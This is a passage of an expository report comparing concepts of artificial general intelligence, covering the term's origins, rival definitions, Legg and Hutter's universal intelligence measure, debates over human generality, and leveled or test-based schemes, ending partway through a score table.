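# Dimensions along which concepts of artificial general intelligence differ

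## The term AGI and the definitions compared here

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a name for an AI system with broad competence, as opposed to one that only plays chess or only predicts the shapes of proteins. People who use the term differ on how broad the competence has to be, how good it has to be, and what kind it has to be. They can therefore agree about everything a system does and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

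In September 2026, for *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser asked Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness whether large language models (LLMs) qualify as AGI. An LLM is a neural network that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then usually train further to follow instructions and to act. Agüera y Arcas thinks AGI arrived with these models. He argues that predicting the next word takes grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world, and that once a system has mastered that task, there is no fixed limit to what people can ask of it. Bach thinks LLMs do not qualify. In his view, a truly intelligent system would not have to take in the whole Internet. It would be more compact than a human being, would have read far less, and would learn and reason better.

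Agüera y Arcas and Bach disagree about whether generality depends only on what a system can do, or also on how efficiently it learned to do it. Agüera y Arcas's argument does not require that LLMs learn from little text, and Bach's complaint would stand even if LLMs could discuss every subject. Each could therefore accept all of the other's observations, and showing that LLMs can complete more tasks would not settle the disagreement.

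### How the term arose

The earliest known use of the term AGI is in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper for a conference on molecular nanotechnology about how new technologies might upset the balance between armed states. Gubrud described AI systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can reason with general knowledge, and that can be used in almost any phase of industrial or military operations that would otherwise need human intelligence. His examples included running a mine, piloting an airplane and planning a battle. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper that reviews nine conceptions of AGI, interpret the comparison with the brain as a requirement about the machine's internal workings. This seems slightly unfair to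 Gubrud, whose next sentence allows that such systems need not follow the brain's design or be conscious, as long as they can replace human brains in the work.

Gubrud's use of the term did not catch on, and it came into circulation independently. Around 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on approaches to powerful, broadly capable AI. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalls that the working title was "Real AI", that he knew this would annoy people, and that he emailed friends for something better. Shane Legg, a former employee of his who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love the name but preferred it to the alternatives. He learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later. *Origin of the Term AGI*, a 2019 blog post, instead relays the recollection of another researcher, Peter Voss, that he, Goertzel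 and Legg chose the name together. The post dates the book, *Artificial General Intelligence*, to 2007, the usual date, while Goertzel's account gives 2005.

In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute describes the term AGI as a reaction against a field that had narrowed to single tasks, as exemplified by the chess computer Deep Blue. Joanna Bryson, who was also working in AI at the time, remembers the term as a pejorative because it implied that everyone outside the AGI camp was working on trivial problems. Some of that work, such as teaching computers to play games, later helped to advance machine intelligence. The two accounts are compatible, and Goertzel's own gives some support to both. He told Muehlhauser (2013), in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, that one of his main aims was to attract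 money and collaborators to his own projects. He also said that the first AGI workshop, in Bethesda in 2006, drew many researchers who had kept quiet about their ambitions to build AGI because they feared for their reputations. Annual conferences followed from 2008.

Companies then adopted the term. An article carried by SPE, the petroleum engineers' society, describes Demis Hassabis, another of DeepMind's founders, faltering on a San Francisco stage in August 2010 before saying that he meant to build "AGI". OpenAI wrote the term into its charter in 2018. METR's *AGI*, a briefing by an organisation that evaluates AI systems, lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and DeepSeek among the companies that have said they intend to build it. The briefing also includes commercial and economic definitions, one of which requires $100 billion in profits and another 10% growth in world GDP. By 2026 some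 executives were saying that AGI had already arrived. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, told a podcaster so in March. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, pointed out that AGI had no universally accepted definition.

### Strong AI, human-level AI and superintelligence

Three older or neighbouring terms often stand in for AGI, and each of them means something a little different.

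"Strong AI" has two senses. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle used it for the thesis that a suitably programmed computer really is a mind and literally understands things. In this sense, a system could do everything a person can do and still not clearly be strong AI. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil later used the phrase for roughly what Goertzel calls AGI. Goertzel avoided it both because of this ambiguity and because its natural opposite, "weak AI", seemed needlessly disparaging as a label for a system like Deep Blue, which was strong at chess.

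"Human-level AI" refers to a level of ability. Many authors treat it as a synonym for AGI, and several of the definitions below include a human level, but ability and generality can vary independently. Agüera y Arcas's examples are the pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, and the first LLMs, which were barely articulate but, he thinks, general.

"Superintelligence" refers to a still higher level of capability. Morris and colleagues reserve the term for a system that outperforms every human across a wide range of tasks. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay that argues against building such systems, requires feats beyond any collection of humans. The essay also distinguishes two senses of AGI. The weak sense covers a general-purpose system at about the average human level, and the full sense covers one that performs roughly all human intellectual tasks autonomously, at expert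 level or better. The full sense is close enough to superintelligence that speakers confuse the two. Agüera y Arcas complains that many people who now say "AGI" mean either superintelligence or consciousness.

### Seven definitions

The seven definitions compared here cover most of the points on which people disagree. Legg and Hutter's definition and Chollet's are of intelligence, and they define AGI only when someone adds how much intelligence is enough. For the definitions by Legg, Shanahan, Marcus and OpenAI, this report follows the wording in Morris and colleagues.

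- Legg, with Goertzel, popularised the description of AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. "Cognitive" here excludes physical work.
- Murray Shanahan, a researcher in AI and robotics, proposed in his book *The Technological Singularity* (2015) that AGI is AI without a built-in specialism that "can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human".
- Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, in a paper of 2007, defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them.
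- François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI series of puzzles, argued in 2019 that intelligence is skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how much skill a system gains on new tasks relative to its prior knowledge and experience.
- Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and a persistent critic of LLMs, wrote in 2022 that AGI is any intelligence that is "flexible and general, with resourcefulness and reliability comparable to ...".
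- OpenAI, in its charter, reserves the term for "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".
- Dan Hendrycks and co-authors, in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), require an AI to "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult".

Most other definitions are variants of these. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) compares several, including a version of Hassabis's in which AGI is a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". This is Legg's definition with a stricter requirement on how many of those tasks the system must be able to do.

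### What AGI is, how to build it, and how to test for it

A definition of AGI specifies what AGI is, not how to build or recognise it, but people often confuse these three questions when they argue about AGI.

A body can enter a discussion of AGI as part of the definition, as a means of reaching AGI, or as part of a test. Someone might hold that "general" includes physical competence, so that a system unable to handle objects is not AGI however well it reasons. Someone else might define AGI purely in terms of thinking, but hold that a machine must first move around in the world to learn enough about it to think well. Morris and colleagues leave open this second possibility, which experience could refute without affecting the definition. Marcus's definition does not mention a body, yet one of the five tasks he proposed for judging success was to work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen,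 which requires limbs of some sort. A critic could accept his definition and reject the kitchen task, or keep the task and conclude that the definition is incomplete.

When Goertzel set up the AGI conferences, he wanted to separate the definition of AGI from the method of building it. He told Muehlhauser that earlier discussions of human-level AI tended to tie the problem to a favoured method, and that he wanted a community that shared a goal and stayed neutral about the approach. The separation still matters for LLMs, because people who share a definition of AGI may disagree about how to reach it. METR records that some researchers expect a few more years of larger models and more data to produce AGI, while others think fundamentally new methods are necessary.

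Tests cause the most trouble because they produce numbers. The usual test is a benchmark, a fixed collection of tasks with a scoring rule. On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra, and the ARC Prize Foundation ran it on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which a system has to work out the rules and goal of unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that the model scored 62.7% with the Foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning between requests. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that he personally thought AGI was here, and three days after the release Huang posted that it had arrived. Neither named a definition or a test. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the Foundation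 said even a perfect score would not prove AGI, because its puzzles are closed and deterministic, unlike the world.

Marcus objected within hours and, Fortune (2026) reports, asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. OpenAI had trained Astra on Nvidia's chips, so the question was fair, but it concerns Huang's motives rather than whether his claim is true. Marcus also had his own test, drawn up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, which requires a system to complete eight of ten tasks. Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* (2026) gives his estimate that Astra might manage one or two. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, a consultancy's comment on the same model, reached the opposite verdict. It objected that several of the ten tasks look more like superintelligence, and that Marcus had helped to develop the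 "well-educated adult" definition before shifting the debate to this harder list. Whether or not this criticism is fair to Marcus, it rightly addresses whether the test fits the definition, which Astra's scores cannot show.

An operational definition specifies which observation or test would decide whether a system meets it. Legg's wording is not operational because it leaves open which tasks and which people count. Hendrycks and co-authors make theirs operational by giving AI systems the kinds of tests that psychologists use to measure human mental abilities. They start from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, an inventory of those abilities that psychologists distilled from more than a century of test results. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which examines whether a claim to AGI would hold under different definitions, notes that the Hendrycks definition does not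 state whether it is enough for a system to perform when prompted.

People often know roughly what they mean by a term before they know how to measure it, so *AI Must Embrace Specialization* goes too far when it argues that a definition nobody can measure is hardly a definition. There is still a case for insisting on operational definitions, but a measurable test can be a poor one. Mitchell makes this point about exams designed for people. A machine that gets a good mark in the bar exam will not necessarily be able to do what a person with the same mark could do.

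### Six dimensions of difference

In this report, a dimension is one respect in which two concepts of AGI can differ while agreeing in others. Shanahan and Legg both measure a system against the range of things humans do, but Shanahan requires that it be able to learn them, while Legg requires only that it be able to do them. Specifying that they differ over learning is more informative than saying they "disagree about AGI", because it tells readers which facts about a machine could lead Shanahan and Legg to judge it differently.

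Six dimensions account for most of the variety among concepts of AGI. The first is scope, the set of tasks or environments in which a system must be competent, which may be paid work, cognitive tasks, or every environment in which an agent could pursue a goal. The second is the standard of comparison, the person or level of performance a system must match. This may be a typical person, a well-educated adult or the best living expert, and these standards differ greatly in difficulty. The third is how a system acquires its knowledge and skills, on which Bach and Agüera y Arcas disagree. The fourth is embodiment, whether AGI needs a physical or simulated body. The fifth ranges from human-like to alien cognition and concerns whether it matters that a system thinks, or fails, in ways that no human does. The sixth is autonomy, the degree to which a system chooses and carries out actions without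 human direction. OpenAI's charter requires a high degree of autonomy, but most of the other definitions do not mention it.

These dimensions are partly related. A scope that includes cooking or plumbing requires a body, and a standard based on what one person can learn in a lifetime implies something about how much experience a system may use. But a position on one dimension seldom determines the rest, so two people can agree on all but one word of a definition and still disagree about whether a particular machine is AGI.

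## The range of tasks a general intelligence must cover

The first dimension is scope. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder, Yann LeCun and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv distinguish four scopes, ordered roughly from widest to narrowest.

- Anything at all. Legg and Hutter's definition has this scope, since it covers every environment that a computer could in principle simulate.
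- Anything important, whether or not humans can do it. Predicting the shape of a protein from its chemical sequence belongs here, although no unaided person can do it.
- Anything humans can do. Legg's later wording, Hassabis's and that of Hendrycks and co-authors belong here, with a restriction to cognitive tasks.
- Anything important that humans can do. OpenAI's charter takes this scope and counts work as important if it is economically valuable.

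The order is only rough because neither of the two middle scopes contains the other. People can do many unimportant things, such as reciting the alphabet backwards, and cannot do some important ones. Someone also has to decide what is important. Under OpenAI's wording, the market determines this, so paid childcare counts more clearly than looking after one's own children.

Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", but their concept has the same difficulty. They require a system that can learn to outdo humans at human tasks and can also learn useful tasks outside the human range, but they don't define utility. Their abstract limits the human tasks to important ones, while their formal definition includes any task that people can do. Probably nobody would object to leaving out the unimportant tasks, but a reader who took the formal definition literally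 would have to test for them.

### Scoring an agent over every computable environment

Legg and Hutter gave the widest scope an exact mathematical form in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They picture an agent and an environment taking turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number, and the agent responds with an action. In one of their examples, two coins land again and again, and the agent earns a reward whenever it has correctly guessed the number of heads. Nobody tells the agent whether the coins are fair, so a good agent will change its guesses if one side keeps coming up. Legg and Hutter define the universal intelligence of an agent as

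Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E.

The symbols have the following meanings.

- π (pi) is the agent, which Legg and Hutter treat as a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action in view of everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is one environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
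- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, a number between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has a low complexity because a very short program can print it. A long string of random digits has a high one because, almost always, no program much shorter than the string will do.
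- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the sum. Each additional bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ (upsilon) is the resulting score.

The weights are necessary because there are infinitely many environments, and equal positive weights would not add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. They point out that intelligence tests already depend on this principle. When a test question is to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10, although the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 produces the same four numbers and then 58.

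Which of two agents scores higher can depend on how the environments are weighted. In a toy case with three environments, of complexity 2, 5 and 10, agent A earns the full reward in the simplest and nothing in the other two, while agent B earns half the reward in all three.

| Complexity K | Weight 2^(−K) | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.03125 | 0 | 0.5 |
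| 10 | 0.00098 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Plain average | | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| Weighted sum | | 0.25 | 0.141 |

B has the higher plain average, but A, which can do only one thing, has the higher weighted sum. B would need to score about 0.89 in every environment to overtake A. An agent that was perfect in the two harder environments and useless in the simplest would have a weighted sum of about 0.032, roughly an eighth of A's. Which agent is more intelligent across "a wide range of environments" therefore depends on the weights.

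The toy case is a little unfair to Legg and Hutter because their full sum contains many simple environments, and an agent that can do only one thing would fail in nearly all of them. They apply this reasoning to Deep Blue, which can only play chess. Chess takes many bits to describe, so it has a small weight. Legg and Hutter conclude that even a crude agent, which only keeps a table of which action was rewarded after which observation, has a higher universal intelligence than Deep Blue. The sum does still favour simple environments. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), which proposes a different way of comparing agents, objects that almost all environments have a complexity above 100, but those at or below 100 almost completely determine the score. Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose of the score. Legg and Hutter wanted to reward agents that correctly prefer simple explanations,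 and giving simple environments a heavy weight does so.

The more serious difficulty is that K depends on which reference machine Legg and Hutter choose. A reference machine is an idealised computer able to run any program, and the length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. Switching machines changes K by at most a constant, the length of a program that simulates one machine on the other. This constant hardly matters for very long strings, but it matters a great deal in the toy case. Suppose that a different reference machine gave the first environment a complexity of 10 and the third a complexity of 2. A's score would fall to about 0.001 while B's stayed at 0.141, which would reverse their order. The change in K is only eight bits, which is very little for a program that has to simulate a computer.

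Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that for any fixed behaviour a computer could carry out, however foolish, there is a reference machine on which it scores close to the highest value any agent can reach. That machine gives most of the weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent sticks to the behaviour, but never gives any reward again once the agent departs from it. They also showed that AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score on the original machine, can score close to the minimum on another. They concluded that Legg-Hutter intelligence, a measure Hutter helped create, is "entirely subjective".

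The reference machines in such proofs are contrived, and Leike and Hutter admit that one of theirs is unnatural. In 2007 Legg and Hutter expected that switching between two simple reference machines would have little effect on the ranking of highly capable agents, and the later theorems do not contradict this. But someone would have to specify which machines count as simple or natural, and in 2015 Leike and Hutter saw no prospect of an answer.

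No program can compute K exactly, so nobody can calculate the score of a real system. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) calls the measure a theoretical definition, unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. Legg and Hutter accept this and suggest approximating the score by testing an agent on a large random sample of environments. The result of any such test would still depend on the choice of reference machine.

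### No free lunch

A well-known theorem seems to rule out competence over such a wide scope. In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved that every search procedure performs equally well when averaged over all possible problems, weighted equally. People call this the "no free lunch" theorem because a procedure can only do better on some problems by doing worse on others.

A similar result holds for prediction, where the reasoning is easiest to follow. Suppose a machine has seen three binary digits, 0, 0, 0, and has to predict the fourth. Two of the sixteen possible four-digit sequences begin this way, one ending in 0 and the other in 1. If all sixteen are equally likely, the machine will be right half the time whether it expects the pattern to continue, expects it to break, or guesses at random. The machine gains nothing by learning from the past, because when every sequence is equally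 likely, earlier digits contain no information about later ones.

Hardly anyone thinks the actual world is like this. Stones keep falling, and people who have eaten a plant safely a hundred times can usually eat it again. Once regular sequences are more likely than irregular ones, the machine that expects patterns to continue does better than the coin, and the theorem no longer applies. Legg and Hutter give this reply to the objection that no free lunch makes universal intelligence impossible. Their measure gives more weight to simple environments instead of averaging over all environments equally. They say they know of no more general theorem that limits what computable agents can achieve on their measure, but they leave open whether there might be one.

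The argument still supports a weaker conclusion, that a system can be general only relative to some range of problems or some weighting of them. A learner has to make assumptions about the problems it will face, and it will do badly on problems that violate them. No system could therefore be better than every other at everything, but people who define AGI by what humans can do have never claimed that one could.

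Goldfeder and colleagues use the theorem to reject any definition whose scope is everything computable. They also argue that a system has finite energy. If it divides this energy among infinitely many tasks, the share of each approaches zero, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks will do better at them. This is a separate claim about resources, although they suggest that it restates the theorem. It assumes that effort spent on one task does not help with the others, but often it does. Somebody who learns to read, for example, has made progress on thousands of tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves mention that training a system on several tasks together can improve its performance when the tasks share structure and damage it when they conflict.

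Goldfeder and colleagues also cite results showing that even some restricted classes of planning problem are intractable in the worst case, though they grant that planning is still possible in practice. These results are better evidence that broad competence will require a lot of computation, but they concern the hardest instances.

Their verdict of "not feasible" does not apply to Legg and Hutter's definition, which describes a quantity that a system can have to a greater or lesser degree. An agent can have some universal intelligence without being strong in every environment, just as an object can have a temperature without being infinitely hot. The verdict would apply if AGI were defined as a near-perfect score on the measure, but Legg and Hutter did not define it that way.

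### The dispute over whether humans are general

Legg and Hutter were unsure how wide a range of problems humans can handle. They thought that people would do well in very simple environments, but that much of the human brain serves the human senses and is "quite specialised". They wondered whether a person's universal intelligence would be much higher than that of some learning algorithms.

The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports an argument that LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, made on a podcast in December 2025. People use "general intelligence" to mean human-level intelligence, he said, but human intelligence is highly specialised and its apparent generality is an illusion. For example, he said humans are terrible at chess because they lack the speed and memory to search through enough possible moves. He added that computers mastered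 calculus decades ago, but robots still cannot do what any cat can.

Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that, as a practical consequence of no free lunch, any finite system must specialise to some degree in the problems it is learning to solve. But he argued that in principle, given enough time, memory and data, a general architecture can learn anything computable. He wrote that both human brains and today's large AI models approximate Turing machines, which are idealised computers with unlimited memory. As for chess, he found it amazing that people had invented the game, as well as science and the 747, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. Elon Musk then posted only "Demis is right", though Goldfeder and colleagues credit the whole argument to both men.

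In a rejoinder published in February 2026, LeCun and his three co-authors deny confusing the two concepts. They take universal intelligence to be the ability to act intelligently in all computable environments, and general intelligence, as Hassabis uses the term, to be the ability to adapt to any computable task given enough time and resources. In their view, humans have neither. Even if the brain is approximately Turing-complete, meaning it could carry out any computation given unlimited memory and time, real people have limited memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. LeCun and his co-authors argue that people feel general because they cannot perceive their own blind spots.

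Magnus Carlsen is widely regarded as the best human chess player ever, yet ordinary computers now beat him easily. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards, not objectively, and that this illustrates how specialised humans are.

The example does not support the conclusion, because how well someone performs is different from how many things they can do. Carlsen's losing to a computer program shows that he plays chess less well than the program, not that he cannot learn chess. If anything, the example suggests the opposite, since chess had no part in human evolution and millions of people have nevertheless learned to play it passably. A mind that had specialised in survival tasks and could learn nothing else could not play chess at all.

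Hassabis's reply about the invention of chess has a different weakness, which matters if the standard for AGI is supposed to be a single person. Many people invented science and the 747 over a long time, with the help of writing and instruments, so these achievements are evidence of what humanity can do rather than of the scope of one brain.

Goldfeder and colleagues give a better example, echolocation, which bats do far better than any human can. But the boundary is not sharp, because some blind people learn to find their way by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes. Safer examples are tasks in which people reach a low ceiling and hardly improve with further practice, such as finding a pattern in data with thousands of variables. Many such tasks seem to exist, so LeCun is right that the human range has limits.

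Being an approximate Turing machine is not enough for general intelligence. An ordinary laptop is one too, since it can run any program that fits in its memory, but nobody thinks a laptop with no software is generally intelligent. It has no way of finding the right program. Hassabis needs a system that can discover procedures from experience, which is quite different from executing procedures that somebody else supplies. A person with unlimited patience and paper could carry out every step of somebody else's chess program by hand and understand nothing about chess. Hassabis does speak of learning, but Turing-completeness is not a reason to think that a system learns well.

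The rejoinder's claim that humans can represent only an "infinitesimal fraction" of all possible functions is also an overreach. The same is true of every finite system, and most of these functions are arbitrary tables of inputs and outputs with no learnable pattern, so failing on them is hardly a blind spot. The fraction of problems a mind can handle depends on how one weights them, just as the ranking of agents A and B did. Humans cover practically nothing if every function counts equally, but they may cover a good deal if regular problems, or problems that actually arise, count for more.

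The remaining disagreement is partly about the word "general". Both sides think that humans can learn a very wide range of things and that this range has limits. Hassabis calls such a mind general, while Goldfeder and colleagues call it specialised. They regard Chollet's statement that human intelligence is "general" only in a limited sense as a contradiction in terms. This is much too strict, since a hospital can be called general without treating every possible disease. They argue more convincingly that researchers may neglect useful abilities that humans lack if humans are the only model of generality.

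The meaning of "general" still affects what people claim about AGI. No finite system could fully qualify under the widest scope, whereas humans already show that an intelligence with human scope is possible. LeCun's statement that there is no such thing as general intelligence therefore doesn't predict what machines will be able to do. On the same podcast, he called it delusional to expect AGI within a year or two, but he argued that the real world is too complicated for language models, which doesn't depend on whether humans are perfectly general.

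### Whether abilities come together

The abilities a general system needs may support or obstruct one another. Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist, argues that they trade off, and her standard example is exploring versus exploiting. A young child tries out unlikely possibilities and learns a great deal about how things work, but is bad at getting dressed and out of the house on time. An adult is good at carrying out plans and correspondingly less open to surprises. If Gopnik is right, there may be no good answer to which of the two is more generally intelligent, because the same trait that helps with one kind of task hinders the other.

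The argument from such trade-offs is compelling for a mind of fixed size. It is less clear how far they constrain machines, because developers can add memory and computing power, and a larger system may do better than a smaller one at both of two competing tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that a system that has to both predict protein structures and fold laundry would probably predict the structures less well than a specialist such as DeepMind's AlphaFold. But they make an exception for a system that sends each task to a specialised part of itself. Such a system would perform both tasks well, so a definition concerned only with scope would give no reason to exclude it.

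The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the related point that a system can perform at a human level without being general, as Deep Blue did at chess. Matching humans on one task, or even fifty, is therefore weak evidence that a system can match them on another, unless there is reason to think the same ability underlies all of them.

Early in the twentieth century, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He attributed the correlations to a general factor, which psychologists call *g*. One might take *g* to be what AGI is supposed to have, and look for it in the test scores of AI systems.

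Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, object that *g* describes how scores vary together across a population and does not measure how general any individual is. In a population of exact copies, scores would not vary, so there would be no *g*, however broad each copy's abilities were. Unlike animals, which belong to species, AI systems have no natural population, so a researcher could get a different factor by adding or removing a few models.

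Legg and Hutter raise another objection, which helps explain Mitchell's warning about exams designed for people. A computer that takes an intelligence test could be just a collection of separate algorithms for number sequences, verbal analogies and the other standard questions, which a person is not.

### Measuring generality separately from capability

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues propose a measure of generality that applies to one individual at a time. They reason that no agent with limited resources can solve everything, so they count an agent as fully general if it solves all tasks up to some level of difficulty, whatever that level is. A simple assistant that could do a wide range of easy tasks but no hard ones would therefore be more general than a savant, though less capable.

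They illustrate the problem with two agents that take the same six tasks of four questions each. Both answer 62.5% of the questions correctly, but the first agent gets some questions right in every task, while the second fails two tasks completely. On the new conception the second agent is more general, although the first seems more general when judged by how much each agent's scores vary from task to task (a variance of 0.016 against 0.203). The two measures disagree because the tasks differ in difficulty. The researchers arrange the questions from easy to hard and find that the second agent answers the easy ones reliably and does much worse on the harder ones. The first is inconsistent at every level of difficulty and gets every question from one subject area wrong.

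The researchers plot the agent's average success, from 0 to 1, against difficulty. They define capability as the area under this curve and generality as the reciprocal of the curve's "spread", so a more compact curve means greater generality. An agent that solves everything up to difficulty 4 and nothing beyond has a capability of 4, and so does an agent that solves 40% of the tasks at every difficulty from 0 to 10. The first has the greatest possible generality because its curve is a single step, and the second has much less. Legg and Hutter's single score, by contrast, combines how well and how widely an agent performs.

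In real data, higher generality does not always come with higher capability. On 25 problems that involved continuing a series of letters, one human participant had higher generality but lower capability than a computer program. In another benchmark, simple agents that learn by trial and error had similar capability to people but higher generality. That result applies only to the problems in the benchmark and does not show that the agents are more general than people in the sense that matters to debates about AGI, so using the measure still requires specifying a scope.

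This measure of generality also requires a scale of difficulty. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues allow researchers to derive difficulty either from the task itself, for instance from its size or how much working memory it needs, or from how many other agents succeed at it. The choice can decide how general a machine appears. If difficulty means what most people find difficult, a machine whose strengths are distributed differently from those of humans will fail at some "easy" tasks and succeed at some "hard" ones. It will then be rated as less general, perhaps only because of that difference.

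## The human standard and the tests used to apply it

People who call a system "human-level" have to choose which humans to compare it with, which tasks to use, and how to combine the results, but they usually don't state these choices. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, concludes that "human-level intelligence" is only "a sociological comparison" and cannot define anything. People differ in ability, education and access to tools, and there is no agreed list of tasks or method for combining the results.

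This is a good reason to state the choices, but not to give up the comparison. Doctors compare a child's height with those of other children of the same age without assuming that there is one correct height. A comparison with people is just as well defined once somebody has specified the people, the tasks and the rule.

Whether a system meets a human standard can depend entirely on which people it is compared with. Suppose that one adult in twenty can program, and that a system writes better programs than 30% of those who can. The system is well below average among programmers, but it is better than 96.5% of all adults, because it beats the 95% who cannot program and 30% of the 5% who can.

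### Percentiles of skilled adults

From the nine conceptions of AGI that they review, Morris and colleagues derive six principles that they think any definition should follow.

- Capabilities, not processes. A definition should concern what a system can do, so a system need not think like a human or be conscious.
- Generality and performance. A system that attempts every kind of task but often gets the answer wrong does not qualify.
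- Cognitive and metacognitive tasks. Physical skills add to generality but are not required. Metacognitive skills, such as learning new tasks and knowing when to ask for help, are.
- Potential, not deployment. It is enough to show that a system can do the tasks, whether or not anyone puts it to work.
- Ecological validity. Tests should resemble tasks that people value in real life, even if other tests are easier to score.
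- A path, not a single endpoint. AGI should have levels, as self-driving cars do.

The second and last principles lead to a matrix that separates narrow systems from general ones on one axis and ranks performance on the other. Its examples of general systems date from September 2023.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | none | calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
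| 1. Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none |
| 3. Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | none |
| 4. Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
| 5. Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | none |

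"Skilled" adults are those who have the skill being tested, so a test of English writing compares the system only with adults who are literate and fluent in English. This prevents a poor programmer from ranking above 96.5% of people, but someone still has to decide who counts as skilled. For example, a system that beats half of the people who know the rules of chess may lose to nearly everyone in a chess club. The jump from Level 1 to Level 2 is also large, because the comparison changes from unskilled to skilled people. An unskilled person cannot translate Hungarian, so a translation system needs almost no ability to reach Level 1, but to reach Level 2 it must translate better than half of the people who know the language.

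To reach a level in the general column, a system has to perform at that level on most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues do not specify what share counts as "most". They expect it to be very high but probably below 100%, since individual humans are not consistently good at everything. Yet they also say that a tester can show that a system is not an AGI at some level just by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. These two statements conflict, because if passing 90% of the tasks is enough, a few failures do not rule out that level. They suggest that failures eventually become too specialised or unusual to matter in practice, which is sensible, but somebody still has to judge when that happens.

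Morris and colleagues placed the chatbots of 2023 at Level 1 because those systems were competent at short essays and simple coding but not at most other tasks. A later version of the paper renames Level 4, originally "Virtuoso", but keeps the 2023 placings, so it doesn't show where the models of 2026 belong. When Forrester called GPT-6 Astra "competent AGI", it was referring to the first of four stages in its own scheme, not to Level 2 or to a measurement against these percentiles.

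The levels are more useful for translating between definitions. Morris and colleagues assign Agüera y Arcas's conception of AGI to Level 1, Legg's and Shanahan's to Level 2, and OpenAI's to Level 4. Three people could therefore say that AGI has arrived and mean three very different levels of performance. The placement of OpenAI's definition is debatable, because the charter does not specify whether a system that "outperforms humans" does better than a typical worker, which is close to Level 2, or better than nearly all workers.

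### Ten abilities of a well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* replaces the open-ended list of cognitive tasks with ten domains taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. Each domain is worth up to 10 points, and a total of 100 counts as AGI. Hendrycks and his co-authors scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Domain | One of the tasks | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
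| General knowledge | Say what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that satisfies several constraints | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall the main conflict in a film seen last weekend | 0 | 0 |
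| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
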